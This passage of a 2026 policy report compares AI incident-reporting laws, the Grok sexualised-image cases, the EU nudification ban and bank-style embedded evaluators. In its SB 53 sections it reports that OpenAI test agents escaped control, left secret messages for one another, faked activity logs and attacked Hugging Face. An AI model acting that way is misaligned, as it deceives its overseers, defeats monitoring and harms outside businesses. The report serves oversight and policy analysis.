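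| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Revenue test for main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main safety duty | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay"; five days for serious cyber breaches under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
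| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to restrict a model | Yes | No | No |
| In force | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* gives California's two deadlines. The law firm O'Melveny gives the penalty, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The developer in the earlier example, with €20 billion in turnover, could owe the EU up to €600 million. California would have to prove several hundred violations to seek the same amount.

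A framework under SB 53 must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standard for these documents. A developer can therefore comply with weak precautions, as long as it describes them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance, but the law provides "disclosure of intentions".

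When a company publishes a promise, others can check whether the company keeps it. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", according to Fortune (2026). The company faced a possible fine under the law, though a small one for a business of its size. Without the law, the group could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a voluntary promise.

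Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the light approach, arguing that experts do not yet agree on standards for dangerous behaviour, so a law that collects information first lets legislators base later rules on risks that have actually appeared. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to avoid regulating too early or too late, because companies must produce evidence and officials can check it. This is a reasonable defence of a modest law, provided the law obtains that evidence.

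### Why California received no report

SB 53 did not lead to a report on the attack on Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. This was because of how the law defines a "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois use the same definition, so New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference.

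Arnold and Llerena (2026) work through the definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer has to report such deception only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

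When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local's account of METR's findings, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The secret messages and faked logs now make it hard to argue that no deception took place.

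KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the statute's wording better. OpenAI designed the test to find out how well its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive their developer or attack a real company.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The attack did limited damage, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But Arnold and Llerena point out that nobody can judge whether such a condition is met without facts that only an investigation would reveal. A report is meant to start that investigation, yet under SB 53 the company doesn't have to report until it knows the condition is met.

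OES did not change its position after the METR report. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is sensible for an incident like a stolen laptop, but it does not explain why the state should not be told when hundreds of AI agents escape a leading developer's control and attack another business. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

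The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. A report must include the date and nature of the incident and whether a frontier model was involved, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The public could not have obtained it through a records request. CalMatters (2025) adds that OES would share the contents with legislators and the governor, possibly with parts blacked out.

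OpenAI voluntarily disclosed more than SB 53 would have required, but it also set the limits of that disclosure. It let the METR and Redwood researchers study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem, which are the questions an official with the power to investigate would have started with.

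### Whether a stronger law would have helped

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks such duties could have helped prevent incidents of this kind. They might have, although a yearly audit can easily miss a flaw that agents find between audits.

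Governor Gavin Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had signed SB 53 and that the law "was designed to be updated" as threats change. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still prefers a federal regulator. Wiener had told KQED in July that SB 53 was a strong law but that the work was not finished.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). The California Legislature adopted a narrower version, allowing OES to recognise federal incident-reporting rules at least as strict as its own. Constantin (2026) reports that a year later, after the attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, the law it had opposed. According to the blogger Goryachev, OpenAI proposed monitoring models during training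 and evaluation and strengthening cybersecurity throughout development.

Those changes address how the agents got out. As Goryachev describes them, they would not widen the definition of a reportable incident, so California might still learn of the next escape from a blog post. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, even if no one is harmed. To keep the burden reasonable, they suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency. They would also let an agency adjust the list of reportable events, because some will become routine.

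### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He did not need an incident report to do so. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was also stepping up a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

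California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. On its first page, his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

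According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that no incident report had revealed. A subpoena therefore produced in weeks what SB 53's reporting system had not. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents and sending mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A court has yet to test the complaint's allegations. OpenAI said in July that the attack showed a need for better monitoring and stronger protections during tests, and that it had been in contact with law enforcement.

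The older laws have some advantages over SB 53. Bonta can ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53 lets him seek a fine of at most $1 million per violation. Nuisance law also doesn't depend on a computing threshold or a definition of deception. But it gives other developers little guidance. They will learn what a safe test environment requires only if the judge rules on that question, and a settlement might leave it unanswered.

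### Authority, equal treatment and speed

General duties gave officials a stronger legal basis than export law had given the US government in June. The Commission can question OpenAI and Anthropic under a statute written for general-purpose models. The companies can dispute whether the Act covers their tests, but they know which articles are at issue, and they can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

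The laws also bind developers that attract no attention. Google, Meta and xAI have the same duties as OpenAI when their models and revenue meet the thresholds. Enforcement has been less even, since the investigations being prepared in Brussels concern the two companies that had been most open about their failures, and Bonta sued one of them. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A reporting duty would correct this only if it covered the incidents that companies now disclose by choice.

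Speed is the clearest weakness. Anthropic received the US export-control order three days after the release of Fable 5. The Commission's formal requests became public about 11 weeks after OpenAI admitted the attack, and after more than 19 weeks the Commission had still not opened a case. Some of that time made the process fairer, because the companies could answer before facing any penalty. But requests for information do not make a test environment safer, and OpenAI and Anthropic continued to develop stronger models throughout.

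Just Security proposes a broader power to stop releases. Regulators could test a model before deployment and pause it if it exceeds a limit set in advance, while leaving developers' training and testing alone to protect innovation. This would have given officials a lawful way to hold back Mythos in April, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents attacked during testing.

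## Grok's sexualised images: from one product to a general ban

When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on laws much older than today's AI companies. Regulators had also used existing laws that January against Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. Users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and authorities in Britain and the EU opened cases under their laws on online platforms. The EU then banned AI systems that make such images, whichever company offers them.

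### How people used Grok

A user needed only a photo and a short written request to make a sexualised image with Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes pictures in which Grok had undressed children, put them in sexual poses and sometimes shown them suffering physical harm, and cites research that found at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Grok also spread the pictures through its own account on X.

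xAI seems to have put little effort into preventing this. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

### Investigations under existing laws

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January 2026 and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline, and on 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk that people in Britain will see illegal content, and to update that assessment before significantly changing the service. Platforms must also take proportionate steps to keep such content away from users and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue,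 whichever is greater.

X first responded with a new monetisation policy for Grok, which Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* describes as an apparent attempt to deflect criticism. By 15 January, the company said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open.

The Online Safety Act did not cover everything Grok could do. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act's duties on illegal content apply to material that users share with one another or find through a search, so they do not apply when a chatbot makes an image for one person in private. Ofcom could therefore investigate an illegal image on X, but not the creation of the same image in xAI's separate Grok app. In the app, it could examine only whether age checks were needed to keep children away from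 pornography.

Other British laws filled part of this gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. On 6 February it became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. Sharing such images was already illegal.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X had to assess and reduce the systemic risks of adding Grok to its platform. It also had to send the Commission a special risk report before introducing any Grok function with a critical impact on those risks. Euronews' *European Commission to open investigation into Elon Musk's X* (2026)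 reports that the Commission could fine X up to 6% of its global turnover.

X had published three yearly risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Any general duty that lets a company assess its own risks has this weakness, because the company also decides what to include. Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

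Some governments outside Europe blocked Grok for a time. European Interest's *European Commission opens new formal investigation against X* reports that several had banned the service or issued warnings by late January, and Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists Malaysia and Indonesia among the countries that took regulatory action. A block takes effect at once but also stops every harmless use of the chatbot.

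The British and EU investigations have been much slower. Ofcom's staff spent part of February and March testing X and Grok with the regulator's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October, after X had fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom dropped the questions about protecting children from pornography to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists the case as open, with no provisional finding. The Commission had not decided its case by 3 December either.

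X therefore changed its product within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, but about ten months after opening a case, neither regulator had ruled on whether X broke the law. Ofcom was not solely responsible for the change, since several governments and much of the press were also pressing X. The change was also incomplete. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, reported in June that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

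Ofcom can ask a court to block a site, but only in serious cases of continuing non-compliance. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee in October, Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), conceded that a court-led process is not especially quick, and suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order temporary measures itself in urgent cases. Such a power might have been useful in the first week of January, when people were still making the images and Ofcom could only ask X to explain.

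### Whether similar tools met the same scrutiny

Other AI tools could undress people in images years before Grok. "Nudification" apps became popular in 2017, and people have downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times, according to Euronews (2026). AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* notes that people also misuse general software, such as face-swapping apps.

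Before the Grok case, Ofcom had fined a nudification site for failing to check its visitors' ages, not for the images it made. The Commission had even less power over such tools, because the DSA covers online platforms and search engines. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains that the DSA can apply to a tool like Grok inside a platform but not to a separate nudification app.

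An audit published in October 2026, *Targeted and Ignored*, gives some idea of what this left out. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and found 50 MEPs "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. But only eight MEPs, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their portrait or biography. Most of the harm was on small sites, often offshore, while the DSA's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms.

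There were still good reasons to start with X. A picture on X can reach far more people than one on an obscure website, and Grok's safeguards may have been unusually weak. Markéta Gregorová, an MEP who worked on the ban, told Soares that most AI providers do not want their systems to make these images and already take measures against it. This was her impression, which a regulator could have tested by giving the same requests to several companies' chatbots, but Ofcom's audit covered only X and Grok.

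### From Grok to a ban

In November 2025, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments intended mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. It contained no ban on nudification. In January, MEPs from across the political spectrum called for one. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak argued that police investigations after the damage was done could not prevent abuse on this scale (quoted in Sumsub, 2026).

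Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces how the ban entered the law. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament each added a version in March. The Parliament voted 569 to 45, according to heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps*. Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May, four months after Ofcom first contacted X. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December, almost 11 months after Ofcom's first contact.

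This was quick for European legislation, partly by luck. When the scandal broke, lawmakers were already considering the Omnibus, which amended the relevant law. A separate bill would probably have taken longer. They also had a deadline, because the Omnibus postponed duties on high-risk AI systems that would otherwise have begun on 2 August. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led the negotiations, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a gap in the law and saw the Omnibus as an opportunity to fill it.

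The ban also came in a package that not all of the ban's supporters liked. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that the final text weakens the AI Act and should never have been proposed. Postponing the high-risk duties leaves people with less protection in areas such as employment and education, where the Act's safeguards will now start in December 2027.

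Britain also took more general steps. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. These measures apply to platforms in general, but they address the spread of images, not their creation. In January the government had confirmed plans to ban nudification tools, though Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*, reports doubts about whether the ban would cover a multipurpose system such as Grok.

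### What the EU ban forbids

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply to providers, who put a system on the market or into service, and to deployers, who use it. Jarovsky (2026) quotes the provisions in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

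A provider breaks the law if its system is meant to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The table applies these conditions to images of adults.

| Situation | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
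| An app intended for undressing people in photos without their consent | Unlawful to offer | Unlawful to use for that purpose |
| A general image tool that readily makes such pictures and has weak safeguards | Unlawful to offer | Unlawful to use for that purpose; lawful for ordinary pictures |
| A tool with adequate safeguards that somebody gets around | Lawful if the provider takes reasonable corrective measures | Unlawful |
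| A tool for making nude pictures of people who explicitly consent | Lawful with a reliable way to collect and prove consent | Lawful with consent |

In Kaplow's terms, the first condition for providers is close to a rule, since an app's advertising will often reveal its purpose. The second is a standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output. Under it, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Regulators must still decide how much reduction is sufficient. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that "this is not a strict prohibition", because it depends on people's intent and how they use a system.

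Companies had to comply before they had final guidance. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The ban has no computing threshold and no minimum company size, so it applies to a two-person start-up as well as to xAI. The maximum fine does depend on company size. A large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while for small and medium-sized firms the limit is whichever is lower. The maker of a nudification app with a turnover of €2 million would therefore owe at most €140,000, and would probably worry more about an order to leave the market.

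Enforcement may also be uneven, and Grok, the best-known product, could again get the closest attention even though the ban covers everyone. The Commission's AI Office supervises Grok because it oversees systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those inside very large platforms. National authorities must deal with many of the small apps. In June, only eight member states had named an authority for this work, Soares reports. In late November, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

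### A rule made after a scandal

Nudification apps had been popular for more than eight years before the EU agreed to ban them. The harm was well known, yet the Commission left it out of its proposal two months before the Grok scandal. The case is therefore good evidence that attention to one product can produce the political will for a general rule. That attention probably also improved the rule, because Grok showed that a chatbot with many lawful uses could do the same harm as a dedicated app. The EU's second condition for providers covers that problem.

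The people in the pictures were harmed before there was a ban. A ban on making new images does not remove old ones, and Shultz and colleagues note that EU law sets platforms no fixed deadline for taking them down. The United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours. If the EU had banned making such images in 2024, when it adopted the AI Act, the ban could have been in force before X's users discovered that Grok would make them.

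In some ways, the EU ban reaches further beyond the Grok case than critics of legislation by scandal would expect, since it covers audio and video, and companies that have never made headlines. But it omits some of what caused the outrage. Many of the Grok pictures showed people in revealing clothing, and the ban does not cover realistic pictures of adults that expose no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. The same limit would probably exclude the AI images of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie that circulated before the Parliament's June vote. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, gave Soares another example: AI images that show Muslim women without their hijabs. Some women may experience these as a serious violation, even though the images need not be sexual.

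A narrow definition gives providers a clearer line to follow and leaves more room for satire and art than a ban on every degrading picture, which would be much harder to apply. Ireland supported the ban but warned other member states, in comments published by the Council of the European Union (2026), that careless drafting could have unintended consequences.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the ones it had. Europe did need a new rule for the separate apps, because the DSA does not apply to them. For Grok on X, the DSA already required a risk assessment before launch, and enforcing that duty in 2025 might have prevented much of the harm. The Commission is responsible for applying both laws to Grok and has yet to decide the older case, which involves plainly illegal images of child abuse.

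## What bank examination shows about watching firms one by one

Bank regulators have long faced the problem of general rules that nobody enforces in time, as with X and Grok. They write rules for every bank and also send examiners to check each one. Because they oversee so many banks, economists can measure what the examinations achieve, which nobody can yet do for AI.

### Rules, examiners and orders

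An American bank needs a charter (a licence to operate) and deposit insurance before it can take the public's money. It must then follow general rules, the most important of which sets a minimum level of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

Examiners look at how each bank manages its risks. They normally do a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks in good condition, and teams of examiners work at the largest banks all year. Examiners grade a bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market prices, and then give it an overall grade. The public does not see the grades.

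An examiner who finds a weakness usually starts by describing it in writing, and the bank's board must respond. If the bank is slow to fix the problem, its regulator can negotiate a formal agreement, order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. Regulators can also limit a bank's growth. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. It lifted the limit in June 2025.

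Some rules bind the regulators too, by limiting how long they can wait to act on a failing bank. In the 1980s, officials let many insolvent savings institutions stay open and lose more money. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that requires regulators to restrict a bank as its capital falls past set levels, and usually to close it within 90 days once its capital is almost gone. Examiners still use their judgement within these limits.

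### What happens when examiners look less, or more

In 1983, the federal body that supervised savings institutions in Texas, Arkansas and three nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, which gave economists an unusual chance to see what happens when examinations become less frequent. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff moved with it, and examinations fell from 261 a year to 173 within about two years.

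*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compares savings institutions in this district with others that faced the same federal rules but had no cut in supervision. The less supervised institutions grew faster, bought riskier assets and relied more on low-quality capital. Their profits rose at first, but they later failed much more often, and their failures cost more.

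The collapse of oil and property prices in Texas in the mid-1980s helps explain why so many institutions there failed, but it is a poor explanation for why they had taken greater risks beforehand. The office also moved for reasons other than the institutions' safety. The study is therefore good evidence that examiners restrained these firms in a way that rules alone did not.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) studied the opposite case, banks that get extra attention, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and records of supervisors' working hours show that the largest few banks in each district get more attention than their size and risk would explain. A bank with $20 billion in assets might rank third in one district and fifteenth in another, so the researchers matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked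 lower in other districts.

The top-ranked banks held safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This suggests that close supervision need not hold a company back. Matching is weaker evidence than the Dallas move, though, because being the biggest bank in a region may change how a bank behaves in ways unrelated to supervision. The comparison is also less informative about the very largest banks, because no lower-ranked bank is similar in size.

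The study also shows that supervision can be uneven. Two similar banks got different amounts of attention only because one had bigger neighbours, and the bank with less attention took more risk.

### One rulebook, two kinds of examiner

Banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor. For many of these banks, the two take turns doing examinations, on a 12- or 18-month schedule that neither the bank nor the examiners choose. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare state and federal ratings over about 15 years, beginning in 1996. Because the schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank, a consistent difference between state and federal ratings of the same bank must come mostly from the examiners.

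Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners then reversed some of the downgrades. Banks also reported worse loans, higher capital ratios and lower returns under federal examiners. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the government aid they received in the financial crisis. Because states differ in many ways, this comparison between them is less certain than the comparison of the same bank under federal and state examiners.

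A general rule therefore does not guarantee equal treatment if people must interpret it. Nobody can run the same test for AI yet, because the British and American institutes do not grade models against a shared legal standard.

One possible reason for leniency is capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the interests of the firms it watches instead of the public's. An examiner may hope for a job at the bank, or may spend so long with its managers that their view of a risk starts to seem natural. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, where a tough rating might mean fewer loans, and some states had fewer resources.

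Regulators can rotate staff to reduce the danger of over-familiarity. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation for not requiring the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. But a new manager must learn the bank from the beginning, and the old one may have been the only person who remembered why an earlier problem mattered.

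### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits had no federal insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning.

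Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published its own account, *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had underestimated some problems and failed to act firmly on others they had seen.

Examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding about it until November 2022. They acted sooner on liquidity, issuing six findings in late 2021. In August 2022 they lowered their rating of the bank's management and began preparing an enforcement agreement, which was still a draft when the bank failed seven months later. By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

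Examiners had plenty of access and legal power. Barr describes supervisors who felt they had to keep gathering evidence before they could act, under a policy that had favoured a lighter approach. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff also shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

Weaker rules made the examiners' job harder. Congress relaxed the requirements for banks of this size in 2018, and the Federal Reserve relaxed its own rules in 2019. Barr's team estimated that under the older rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The 1991 law did not force anyone to act either, because its trigger was the bank's capital, and accounting rules let the bank leave most of its bond losses out of that figure. A compute threshold that fails to cover o1-mini has the same flaw,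 because it relies on a measure that doesn't reflect the danger.

It is reasonable to be wary of an agency's review of itself, and people still disagree about who was to blame. In June 2026 an outside investigator, Stephen J. Scott, was starting another inquiry into the Federal Reserve's handling of Silicon Valley Bank and promised "facts, not politics". Observers doubted that the inquiry would be apolitical, judging by the title of Campbell (2026), *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*.

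Other supervisors have hesitated too. Switzerland's regulator used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. US regulators have recently made it harder for examiners to criticise banks and to escalate a criticism. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the regulators to drop these policies because of the risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Barr's findings support that concern, although a bank also needs some protection from an examiner who is wrong.

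### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed something like a resident examiner for AI (Amodei, 2026). He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and that developers needed to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. As a first step, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its training process and its finished models. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent and committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors.

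The proposal addresses a weakness in government testing, which rarely covers what happens inside a company before release. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records might have understood the early signs of the Hugging Face attack sooner than the company's engineers did. But Silicon Valley Bank's case suggests that acting on a warning sign is often harder than seeing it.

Anthropic began working in October with six people from METR, a nonprofit. They have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

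Amodei wants to make the practice compulsory. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation in November. Anthropic had already proposed in June that every frontier developer hire an independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the plan included a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Under the voluntary arrangement, Anthropic chose its own evaluator, METR.

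### The power to compel

Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and a specialist in bank regulation, told CNBC that comparing Amodei's proposed evaluators to bank examiners leaves out the powers that make examiners effective. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), published by 凤凰网, summarises her argument. Examiners can have a bank stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its management, and in extreme cases can have it closed. Amodei's evaluators could investigate and publish, but could not stop a company from training or releasing a model. Hill thinks that if the company also chooses the evaluators, decides what they see and may ignore them, they look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help.

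Evaluators have some influence. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto but said they can find risks that a developer missed and make sure it knows the facts when it decides. Publishing the findings adds pressure, since executives may have to explain to customers, investors and a court why they released a model after a public warning. But a company can survive bad publicity, and may accept some if it believes a rival is about to overtake it.

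Amodei also called in June for government to be able to block dangerous models, which critics could see as an attempt to lock in Anthropic's lead, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Taken together, his proposals would have evaluators do the examining and officials give the orders. That could work if the evaluators had to report serious findings to an agency with the power to act on them. Hill's objection still applies if there is no such agency.

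Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm audits at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned about independence. She told CNBC that METR has faced suspicion over its financial and personal ties to AI companies, hires from them, and has focused on Anthropic and OpenAI for years with almost no duty to rotate. She wants an outside body to decide who is qualified to evaluate, what they may inspect and who must receive their findings. Her concern resembles the GAO's complaint about case managers, but the problem is harder to fix when so few people have the necessary skills.

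Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies' manifestos, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason for somebody else to write the evaluators' terms, even if the proposal is sincere.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest terms that would make evaluators more like bank supervisors. An independent body would pay evaluators from a fund to which all participating developers contribute. Some bank supervisors are also funded by fees from banks, but a bank cannot withhold its fee over a finding it dislikes. Evaluators would take a concern to a named executive, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a deadline at each step. As a last step, somebody outside the company could halt a short list of actions,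 such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a closed environment.

### The first reports from inside

METR published its first results from this kind of access to Anthropic on 5 November. It agreed with the company that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research, in which AI does the work of developing more AI. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An internal compliance department would probably not have published that disagreement.

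The public cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and to disclose that material had been redacted.

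OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them was Apollo Research, and enough of its terms are public to compare them with those of METR and a bank examiner.

| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | A public agency | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Team and stay | Resident all year at the largest banks | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months |
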